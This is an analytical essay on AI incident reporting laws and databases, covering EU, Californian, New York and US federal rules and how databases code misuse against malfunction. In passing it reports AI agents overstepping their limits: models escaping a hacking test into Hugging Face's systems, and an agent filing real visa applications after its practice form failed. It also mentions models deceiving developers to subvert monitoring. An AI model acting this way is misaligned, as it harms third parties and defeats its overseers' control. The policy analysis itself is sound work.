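Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. It matters more for enabling harms than Article 73, because a fraudster or hacker is far more likely to use a general-purpose model than an exam-scoring system.

The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and a model is a component from which companies build systems. The draft guidance therefore does not cover this duty. It refers providers to Commitment 9 in the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can use to demonstrate compliance, and to separate Commission guidelines on how to apply the term "serious incident" to models.

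According to Fischer and Presta, the Commission has clarified in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The cybersecurity category is probably the most promising way to bring enabling harms under EU reporting rules. If a criminal uses a model to break into a company, a breach has occurred even if the model did not malfunction. The model's provider could still argue that the incident should be attributed to the criminal rather than the model, and the Act's wording does not settle the question.

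### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of the most advanced models. Its purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, as Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*. Members of the public can also report to the Office of Emergency Services, but only developers are obliged to. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

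- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

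Developers must report some of these cases even if the model did not malfunction. If a thief steals a model and uses it to injure people, that is an enabling harm, and the developer would have to report it. The same is true if a terrorist builds a weapon with a model's help and the attack is large enough. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), California requires large developers to assess two risks, the development of bioweapons and a model's escape from human control.

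The law excludes most enabling harm because its threshold is so high. An analysis by the California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The romance-scam syndicate in Taiwan took about $30 million, so its crimes would have fallen far short of that sum even if it had used a Californian frontier model for every message. Smaller harms count only if they involve bodily injury or death and result from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control, and fraud usually meets neither condition.

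New York lawmakers first proposed a threshold of death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, for the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The final version uses California's definition instead. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Both laws take effect at the beginning of 2027 and require developers to report within 72 hours. This deadline is shorter than California's, but it does not widen the range of harms that must be reported.

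### The Hugging Face dispute

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to do this, so one might expect laws that focus on malfunctions to cover it.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's AI safety law, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The breach injured nobody and was not a catastrophe, so the best argument for reporting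 it would have to rest on deception. Lawyers would then have to decide whether the models had deceived OpenAI, and whether a test of hacking skills was "designed to elicit" such behaviour.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need a mandatory report to sue OpenAI in November. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) describes the lawsuit, in which he blames the breach on a lack of safeguards.

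OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. Whether OpenAI had to notify anyone remains disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta doubt that it met the Act's definition, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property.

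The dispute complicates the criticism that AI laws favour malfunctions. The Hugging Face breach was clearly a malfunction, but it did too little damage to meet California's reporting threshold. A criminal who used a working model to do the same damage would also have fallen below the threshold. Severity thresholds exclude ordinary harms whether or not the system malfunctioned. In the EU, the draft guidance adds a second obstacle to reporting that applies only to harms in which the system worked.

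### Proposals for broader reporting

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, responded to the breach in September. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends that governments:

1. require companies to report near misses;
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases;
4. require more reliable ways of attributing actions to particular AI agents;
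5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. pilot legal protection for companies that report early and candidly;
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

These proposals would have covered the Hugging Face breach and would produce more reports of models misbehaving. They would do less to increase reports of enabling harms, and mostly by accident. If California extended its rule on catastrophic risk to near misses, a foiled attempt to build a bioweapon with a model's help might become reportable. Better attribution could reveal that an AI agent had carried out a break-in, even if a criminal had ordered it. But none of the seven recommendations would require a company to report a successful fraud in which its model did what the customer wanted.

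### The US federal steps of October 2026

No federal law gives AI developers a general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models before it causes concrete harm, but older laws apply to some of the consequences. As Merken and Scarcella explain, a public company that suffers a cybersecurity incident must disclose it within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed. These duties apply however the intruder got in, so they already produce records of some enabling harms, but those records need not mention AI.

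In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force formally adopted its charter and put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

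The next day, three federal agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate advanced AI agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent breaches its operator's limits through significant "uninstructed actions", even if nobody outside the company is affected. They define a near miss as an occurrence that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the agencies also created channels for sharing information about both.

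Hoefer's example of a probable control incident is an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two periods. The State Department processed none of them. This would be far too minor to report under California's law, so the federal definition covers much smaller failures.

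It also excludes enabling harm, because an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network on its own initiative, that is a control incident, but the same break-in is not one if a criminal running the agent ordered it, even though the hospital suffers the same damage. The distinction is useful to engineers who want to know when they are losing control of their systems, but a count of AI harm based on it would omit cases in which an agent followed a malicious person's instructions.

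Michael's process may turn out to be broader. Hoefer says the task force is interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. A duty to report jailbreaks would capture some enabling harms, such as when a criminal jailbreaks a model to get help with a crime. As with the blocked police search, such a case would qualify because a safeguard had failed. The duty would miss a scammer who asks a chatbot for friendly messages in good English, because that doesn't require a jailbreak.

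All of these schemes also rely on the developer to report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, and call for independent incident reporting. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer might have no logs of the attack and no way of knowing it had happened.

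## How harms are lost before they reach a database

No law requires anyone to report most AI harms. A harm usually reaches a public database only if several people in turn notice it, record it and pass the news on. Mengesha and colleagues describe this route as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Three invented cases show how harms get lost. In the first, a shop's public chatbot malfunctions and abuses customers. In the second, the retired man sends bail money to a caller with his grandson's voice, which in this version is definitely a clone. In the third, the students' writing gets worse.

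### The six filters

Detection means that someone notices the harm. The chatbot's customers notice immediately, because the insults are on their screens. The retired man finds out when he next speaks to his grandson, although some fraud victims, such as donors to a fake charity, never find out. The students may notice nothing, because they can't compare their essays with the ones they would have written if they had never used a chatbot. A researcher would have to look for the decline in years of test results.

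Attribution means that someone connects the harm to AI. The customers know they were talking to a chatbot, but the man knows only that he heard his grandson's voice. The students' teachers could blame smartphones or large classes just as easily as chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues word this filter as "the harm is recognised as an AI failure", which favours malfunctions. The voice generator did not fail, so on a literal reading this filter would exclude the fraud even if the man knew the voice was cloned. A better test is whether anyone recognises that AI played a part.

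A record of the harm then has to exist and survive. The shop has its chat logs and the customers have screenshots. The man's bank statement shows that money left his account but not what persuaded him to send it, and a police officer may simply write "fraud". Official forms may also have no place for the information. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts how many complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center mention AI, but the bureau did not collect an AI label in 2023 or 2024. Schools keep exam results for decades but seldom record how much each student used a chatbot.

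A harm is disclosed only if the record of it reaches someone who will report it. A customer may post a screenshot because it is funny. The defrauded man may be too ashamed to tell anyone, and his bank gains nothing by publicising the fraud. A diffuse harm can have a fairly good chance of being disclosed, because a researcher who has measured the students' decline will want to publish the result.

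A reported harm reaches a database only if AIID's volunteers or AIM's software pick up the report. The rude chatbot may appear in dozens of newspapers, and picking up any one of those reports is enough, whereas the fraud may get one paragraph in a local paper. A study of the students could make national headlines.

The last step is the scope check, when editors or software apply the database's definition of an incident. Under AIID's definition, the chatbot case would qualify if the editors accepted that the chatbot's abuse harmed customers, and the fraud if a source confirmed the clone, but the students' decline would rarely qualify.

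Mengesha and colleagues give an example of a harm that is likely to disappear entirely. A credit-scoring model in a country where people don't speak English penalises residents of certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist covers the story, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

### Multiplying the chances

Several biases operate across these stages, including the media's taste for drama and victims' unequal ability to make themselves heard. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they "compound multiplicatively". The paper gives no formula, but the usual rule for a chain of events supplies one:

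chance of being recorded = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Here p₁ is the chance that someone detects the harm, p₂ is the chance that someone attributes a detected harm to AI, and so on up to p₆, the chance that a report the database has picked up fits its scope. Each chance applies only to harms that have passed all the earlier filters. This condition matters because the filters affect one another. For example, a man who knows that a machine imitated his grandson has a better story for a newspaper than one who thinks a stranger did, so disclosure is probably more common among frauds attributed to AI than among frauds in general.

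The probabilities in this table are illustrative guesses. The last column shows the share of frauds the database would record if the filter in that row let every case through and the other filters stayed the same.

| Filter | Public chatbot failure | Cloned-voice fraud | Chatbot's advantage | Frauds recorded if this filter were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 times | 0.81% |
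| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 times | 2.16% |
| Recording | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.30% |
| Disclosure | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 times | 3.24% |
| Capture | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 times | 2.16% |
| Scope | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.1 times | 0.72% |
| All six | about 25% | about 0.65% | about 38 times | |

If these guesses are right, a chatbot failure is about 38 times as likely as a cloned-voice fraud to reach the database, even though it is at most three times as likely to pass any single filter. If the database held equal numbers of each, about 38 frauds would have occurred for every chatbot failure.

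Attribution and disclosure account for most of the gap, each contributing a factor of three. Disclosure has the most room for improvement because it is the step least likely to succeed. If every victim's record reached someone willing to report it, the database would hold 324 of every 10,000 frauds instead of 65. Better attribution might help more than the table shows, because a victim who knows about the clone may also be more willing to talk and more interesting to journalists.

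Widening the definition to admit every fraud would raise the total only from 65 to 72 in 10,000. If a database already admits 90% of the frauds it picks up, admitting the rest can increase the total by only a ninth, whatever the other five guesses are. The 90% is also a guess, but it is plausible because both AIID and the OECD define incidents broadly enough to include fraud committed with a working AI system.

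Definitions still matter for two reasons. First, a clearer definition could bring in more reports, because contributors who know that a database accepts fraud may submit more cases. Second, databases apply a much stricter scope filter to diffuse harms. If a database admitted only 5% of the reports it received about such harms, a broader definition could increase the number of those entries up to 20-fold, but it would not help record a decline that nobody had measured or linked to AI.

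### Why victims often cannot tell

Some AI-enabled crimes come to light only because the tool works badly. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the candidate's lips did not match the voice, or the sound of a cough or sneeze did not match the video. A better deepfake would not have shown these signs. As the tools improve, such crimes are likely to become harder to attribute to AI, even if people become more aware of the danger.

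Victims also cannot see the scale of an operation. According to the FBI, investment fraudsters use AI to produce thousands of conversations that appear different from one another. Each victim has only one transcript, while an investigator with hundreds might realise that a small gang could not have written them all without AI.

After a computer break-in, the evidence is usually split between organisations. A bank can examine its own network, but it cannot see what the intruder asked a chatbot beforehand. The chatbot's provider may have those requests without knowing whether the attack succeeded. Anthropic contributed data on 793 malicious actors to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, and the median actor had sought AI help with about 15 attack techniques. Yet Mengesha and colleagues found no source that sorted financial-sector breaches by how much AI was involved. They searched AIID for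 AI-enabled attacks that led to breaches at large financial firms, and found one match for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year.

The FBI's complaint figures give some idea of how many victims suspect AI. In 2025, the bureau received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses, but total losses to investment scams, including complaints that didn't mention AI, exceeded $8 billion. The FBI takes the difference as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the difference could also mean that most of the fraudsters did not use AI.

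About 6% of the roughly 73,000 investment fraud complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that about 85% concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The true share involving AI could lie anywhere between these figures. It could even be below 6%, because people who have read about voice cloning may suspect a clone when the caller was just a good mimic.

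Children and teenagers mentioned AI in 2.7% of their complaints to the FBI, compared with 1.6% for people aged 60 and over. Young people may be better at recognising AI, but they also suffer different crimes. Extortion was their most common complaint, while phishing and spoofing were most common among older people.

A reporting rule can remove the need to work out what caused an incident. American companies that operate self-driving cars must report certain crashes if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the collision, whether or not it was to blame. This rule depends on a signal that the system was in use, and telephone companies have no comparable signal that a voice on the line is synthetic.

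### Who keeps quiet

Even victims who understand what happened seldom complain. Mengesha and colleagues cite research based on American surveys from 2005 to 2017, in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The surveys predate the spread of voice cloning, and victims can also go directly to a journalist. Still, the surveys suggest that 10%, the illustrative share of frauds attributed to AI that are both recorded and disclosed, is too high.

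Companies have their own reasons not to report incidents. In Verizon's data on large financial firms, confirmed breaches made up about 87% of security incidents in the year to October 2024 and 96% the following year. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that attackers succeed so often. They think it more likely that firms handle failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators mainly when someone has stolen data. If so, near misses would be the cases most likely to go unrecorded.

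Harms that occur when people rely on an AI system's output can also stay hidden until someone sues. By the end of 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union had documented ten wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches, all of which had reached the courts or the press. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 facial recognition searches by April 2023, and nobody systematically counts the searches by state and local police, who do most of this work. The ten documented arrests are therefore a minimum and give little idea of the true number.

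### What makes the news

AIID and AIM draw mainly on journalism, so they mostly record the harms that journalists cover. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that AIID held in March 2025, and warns that the collection is neither complete nor representative. Journalists favour events that are surprising or controversial, cover some groups of victims more than others, and are likely to miss harms that nobody has yet investigated or described clearly. Contributors then submit only a small fraction of the published stories, and almost all the stories they submit are in English. Atherton told Booth that all the reporting in the world captures "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

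News outlets do cover some enabling harms, such as the $25.6 million scam cited in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. But the average loss in the AI-related complaints to the FBI was about $40,000. A loss of that size can ruin a family, yet a national newspaper is unlikely to report it.

Investment fraud gives a rough idea of how many harms are lost after victims report them. In 2025, the FBI received 4,356 investment complaints that mentioned AI. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for Americans who had lost money to deepfake investment scams that year and found 21 matching incidents. The comparison is imperfect, since one AIID incident can cover thousands of victims and the FBI's figure includes uses of AI other than deepfakes. But all 4,356 complainants had already noticed the harm, mentioned AI and told an authority. The FBI's annual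 report gives only totals, and AIID's editors do not normally create incidents from totals.

Richards and colleagues decided not to use the number of articles in an AIID entry as a measure of public interest after learning how contributors work. One prolific contributor often supplies most of the articles about an incident. One of these contributors said that they stop searching when new articles no longer add anything interesting, or when they run out of time.

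### Who gets the blame

AIID's records name both the developer and the deployer in 71.5% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied. The same organisation holds both roles in almost 45% of incidents, and a large technology company holds at least one in 35%. Neither the developer nor the deployer is known in 9.4%, and about 80% of these cases involve deepfakes. In one, an anonymous caller phoned two Canadians, imitated their son's voice, posed as his lawyer and asked for legal fees.

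The small share of anonymous cases could mean that such crimes are rare or that they rarely get into the database, and the records cannot show which. The share also appears to be growing. Booth reports that the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023, although this figure includes cases with a known deployer. Atherton explained that when a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, reporters name Meta but not the tool that made the fake. The database can then show which platform carried the scam, but a voice-cloning company cannot use it to learn how often criminals choose its product.

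A database might recover some of the missing detail if companies explained their own incidents. AIID began labelling official responses in 2023 for this purpose. Richards and colleagues found 163 labelled reports across 48 incidents, but only five were official, proactive statements from a developer or deployer, and those five gave little technical detail. Most of the rest described what victims, campaigners or legislators had done, or quoted a spokesperson a journalist had approached.

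Knowing whom to blame did not make a response more likely. Incidents in which the developer also deployed the system made up 45% of the database but 33% of the incidents with responses. The share of incidents with no known developer or deployer was about three times as high among those with responses as in the whole database. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded new laws because they had nobody to hold responsible.

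The main example is an enabling harm that left almost no physical evidence. In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The police recovered no images, which made it hard to trace the source. But parents wrote to one another, organised meetings and demanded action from the school, and a 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied lawmakers in Washington. The incident's entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) has 21 responses. Determined victims can evidently make up for missing evidence, but they have to know that AI was involved and have the time and confidence to campaign.

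### What companies tell investors

Listed American companies must tell investors about important risks and losses, so their filings might reveal harms that journalists miss. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 annual reports, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024.

Company filings seldom mention actual AI incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) linked 307 of 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed American companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident. Only four incidents (1.3%) appeared in enough detail to identify, and three more appeared only through a related legal matter. For another 278, the companies discussed a similar technology or a similar harm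 in general terms, but the language matched both in only 84 of those cases.

The search seems to have been reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures they had missed. They also stress that the apparent lack of disclosure does not show that any company broke the law, since companies need to disclose only what matters to investors.

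The study cannot show what share of all AI incidents companies disclose, because every case in it had already passed the six filters and entered AIID. It does show that an investor could not reconstruct AIID's list from company filings. It probably also leaves out many enabling harms, because Chincholikar and Chawla had to exclude 398 incidents whose records named only individuals or generic actors, which is how an anonymous scammer would normally be recorded.

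The incidents that companies disclosed to investors had mostly cost them money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car unit. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content led to an identifiable disclosure. None of the 58 incidents in which the company had developed the AI system but not deployed it did either, although with only seven disclosures in total this could be chance. If a thief uses a company's voice generator to rob a pensioner, the company usually has no loss that it must report to its shareholders.

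## How incidents are classified, and what the records show

Testing whether a database favours malfunctions requires sorting its incidents by cause, and the result depends partly on which causes the sorting scheme allows for. The main schemes differ in how they classify enabling harms such as Incident 1566, one of Atherton's summer 2026 additions to the AI Incident Database (AIID). In November 2025, a resident of Indore, India, reportedly lost about $2,000 after an AI-generated voice impersonated a relative. The voice fooled the victim, so the voice generator presumably worked as intended.

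### Four ways to code one fraud

Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is a scheme for working out why an AI system failed. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the scheme connects the goal of the system's deployment, the methods the system used and the likely technical causes of its failure. Outsiders can usually tell what a system was for but seldom know exactly why it went wrong, so annotators keep known causes separate from probable ones. The scheme suits a case like the delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026 after failing to detect the glass. An engineer could enter navigation as the goal, computer vision as a method and too few examples of glass walls in the training data as a possible cause.

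The Indore fraud also has a clear goal (imitating a voice) and a clear method (speech synthesis), but nothing failed. An annotator has to leave the technical cause open or treat a missing safeguard as the failure, such as the lack of any check that the relative had agreed to have their voice copied. The EU's draft guidance similarly makes misuse reportable only when a documented safeguard fails. This is hardly a defect in GMF, which engineers designed to analyse failures, but it makes GMF unsuitable for measuring how common misuse is.

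*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, requires four elements: an entity that experienced harm or potential harm, the harm itself, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The link can count as direct even if the harm passes through another person's decision, as long as the harm would not have occurred had the system not been involved or had it behaved differently. The paper counts deepfake pornography as an AI harm and describes it as misuse rather than a failure of the AI. It excludes a 2017 crash in which a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check and the AI played no part.

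CSET also divides harms into tangible ones, such as injuries and financial losses, which a third party can observe and verify, and intangible ones, such as discrimination. Its annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms. For example, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and it was debatable whether the fans who missed the match had suffered harm or only disappointment. In the version of the framework that CSET applies to AIID, a tangible harm needs a specific, potentially identifiable victim. An intangible harm needs only a group that someone can describe, such as people whose Black-identifying names brought up more Google advertisements for criminal record checks. This leaves some room for diffuse harm, but less for a small financial loss spread over a whole population, because financial losses count as tangible.

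The Indore case easily meets three of CSET's four conditions. The fourth, the link, raises the same difficulty as AIID's test, since a good human mimic might have got the same money. Hoffmann and Frase's deepfake example suggests the same answer, because they do not ask whether a photomontage made without AI would have hurt the victim just as much.

CSET also records how autonomously the system operated. At the lowest level, "human-in-the-loop", the system offers an output and a person chooses whether to proceed. Engineers usually think of that person as a safeguard. An annotator would probably choose this level for the Indore fraud, even though the person making the choice was the criminal.

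The third scheme comes from the AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiled from existing literature. Its causal taxonomy has three fields: the entity presented as the main cause (human or AI), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. A second taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains, including malicious use. The Indore fraud would be classified as human, intentional and post-deployment, under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". The scheme therefore has an obvious place for enabling harm, but anyone filling in the entity field has to choose between the criminal and the AI system, even when the harm needed both.

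That choice seems to lead to mislabelled incidents. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows labels for 988 incidents, of which 416 are intentional. Only 281 of the 988 have a human as the main cause, and eight more have some other or ambiguous cause, so at least 127 incidents must be labelled as both intentional and caused by AI. A few may involve systems that someone deliberately built to deceive, which MIT's definition of "intentional" covers, but others are probably misuse cases in which the classifier named the AI as the cause instead of the person using it.

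The OECD's scheme is the broadest. Its 29 reporting criteria, published in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), are meant to let countries report incidents in a common form while adapting their responses to their own laws. Public entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) give an idea of what such records look like, with fields for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm, the business function, the task the system performed and the OECD principle at stake. A fraud like the one in Indore would appear as economic harm from content generation. No field separates malfunction from misuse, so readers have to look for the difference in each entry's software-written explanation.

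| Scheme | What it records about cause | The Indore fraud |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal, method and likely technical cause of failure | Voice imitation by speech synthesis, with no obvious failure |
| CSET | Whether the harm has a direct link to an AI system, and how autonomous the system was | Financial loss linked to a voice generator under human control |
| MIT | Main cause, intent, timing and risk domain | Human, intentional, post-deployment, fraud |
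| AIM's public fields | Task and business function | Economic harm from content generation |

None of these codings includes what the voice generator cost, how many extra calls it allowed the fraudster to make, or what the fraudster would have used without it. Suppose one fraudster had imitated relatives by phone for years and switched to voice cloning to save effort, while another was bad at mimicry and could not have started without the software. The two frauds would get identical codes, although stricter controls on voice generators might prevent only the second. Hoffmann and Frase allow users to add fields, so a database could easily include this information. It is much harder to find, because a news report about a $2,000 theft rarely covers how the thief would have managed without AI.

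### Misuse is the largest category

System failures were the second-largest of MIT's domains on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page as it stood in mid-2026. If the database recorded mainly malfunctions, they should be by far the largest. An earlier copy of the page did show them first by a wide margin.

| MIT domain | Earlier copy | Mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 157 | 283 | +126 |
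| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 270 | 261 | −9 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 200 | 219 | +19 |
| Misinformation | 92 | 109 | +17 |
| Privacy and security | 70 | 76 | +6 |

The page lists only the five largest domains. The other two are human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance on AI, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. If each incident has one domain, these two together account for the remaining 40 of the 988 incidents.

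Malicious use's lead over system failures is too small to rely on heavily, because moving 12 incidents from the first domain to the second would reverse the order. The number of system failures has already fallen by nine, so some labels must have changed or some records must have been removed. A language model assigns the labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the software summarises the reports on each incident, assigns the risk categories, and then rates the severity of the harm in a separate step. Early spot checks suggested that the severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents.

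Human experts do not always agree on these labels either. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers and eight models independently classified the same ten incidents. The reviewers' agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is usually considered "fair". On the domain labels, most models agreed with the reviewers' final decisions about as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. But with ten incidents, one changed label moves the result by ten percentage points.

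The software must also choose one domain for each incident. AIID's summer additions include celebrity deepfakes used to sell honey-based supplements as treatments for Alzheimer's. These could count as either fraud or misinformation. A deepfake scam that also exposed a platform's poor moderation would still be assigned only one domain.

A more serious complication is that malfunctions are scattered over several domains. Of the 261 incidents under system failures, 253 concern a lack of capability or robustness, meaning that a system did not perform reliably. Another 115 incidents concern unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, and 105 concern false or misleading information that a system inadvertently produced. Together, these three groups contain 473 incidents, or 48% of the total, against 29% for malicious use. This total is crude, since a biased system may be doing exactly what its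 owner wanted. Still, malfunctions in a broad sense probably outnumber misuse among these 988 incidents, even though misuse is the largest single domain.

The count also lags behind the database. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, a set of interactive charts based on AIID's records, is more up to date and covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Malicious use is again the largest domain, followed by system failures. The initiative reports that about half of the incidents were caused intentionally, compared with 42% of the 988 on AIID's page. Deepfake video generation is the most common purpose of the systems involved.

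These figures are hard to reconcile with a simple bias towards malfunctions. AIID's editors accept cases in which the AI worked and a person did the harm, and such cases now make up a large part of the collection. A weaker form of the claim could still be true if misuse makes up an even larger share of incidents in the world than in the database.

The tracker also estimates each system's risk class under the EU AI Act, placing 26% of incidents in the high-risk class and 5% in the prohibited class. Article 73's reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so roughly three-quarters of the recorded incidents would fall outside it regardless of whether misuse counts as an "incident". This estimate is rough, because the models in MIT's pilot did worst at classifying EU risk level. Four of the eight agreed with the human reviewers less often than chance would predict.

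### From driverless cars to deepfakes

Before 2023, the systems cited most often in AIID included self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation. Booth reports that incidents involving deepfake video have since outnumbered all three combined. Reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022, the largest increase of any domain. In 2025, fewer incidents involved discrimination or AI-generated misinformation, and more involved people's relationships with AI systems, including delusions linked to chatbots.

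In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, fraud and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, as did intentional incidents generally. The share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents.

Atherton's roundups show the pattern continuing into 2026. Impersonation for profit was the largest theme among the 108 incidents that AIID added between November 2025 and January 2026, and Atherton called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". In the summer batch of 148, he placed 25 incidents under influence operations and 12 under synthetic sexual imagery, which together with the 27 scams make up 43% of the batch. Eighteen incidents involved robots, vehicles and other physical systems, and 19 involved errors in legal filings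 and other formal records.

Part of this shift must be real, because convincing deepfakes were much harder to make before 2022. But it also depends on what interests journalists. The editors wrote in an earlier 2026 roundup that deepfake scams are prominent in reporting and therefore in what the database takes in. AI Incident Database (2026) adds that local news in other languages matters because scammers often impersonate people whom only a local audience would recognise. AIID's scope has also widened since its early focus on failures.

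A type of incident can also become more frequent while its share of reports falls. The OECD's analysis of AIM found that news-reported incidents rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025, about 3.5 times as many, though part of the rise may come from AIM's change of method in 2024. Over that period, a type of incident whose share halved would still have become about 76% more frequent. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes took up a growing proportion of coverage, some came and went, and others declined.

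### People who never used the system

The evidence on victims is another reason to doubt that the databases mainly record products failing their users. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed 499 incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video). The incidents came from AIID and AIAAIC, the other large collection edited by people. The paper left out AIM because software selects AIM's entries and its definition of an incident is broader.

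Two of the researchers coded each incident for the type of output, the people harmed, the harm they suffered and the causes. They trained on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently, and met to settle their disagreements. They could assign each incident up to two kinds of victim and any number of causes. Where the reports did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed someone had. For example, after a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they coded the case as if the decision had been wrong.

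Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not knowingly used the AI system. Those harmed included people depicted in deepfake pornography, companies deceived by fake executives, and magazines flooded with machine-written submissions. Harms to autonomy, largely impersonation, were the most common category, and all but one case affected someone other than the user. Only harms to reputation tended to fall on users.

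The causes follow a similar pattern:

| Stage at which the problem arose | Incidents | Share of the 499 | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198) |
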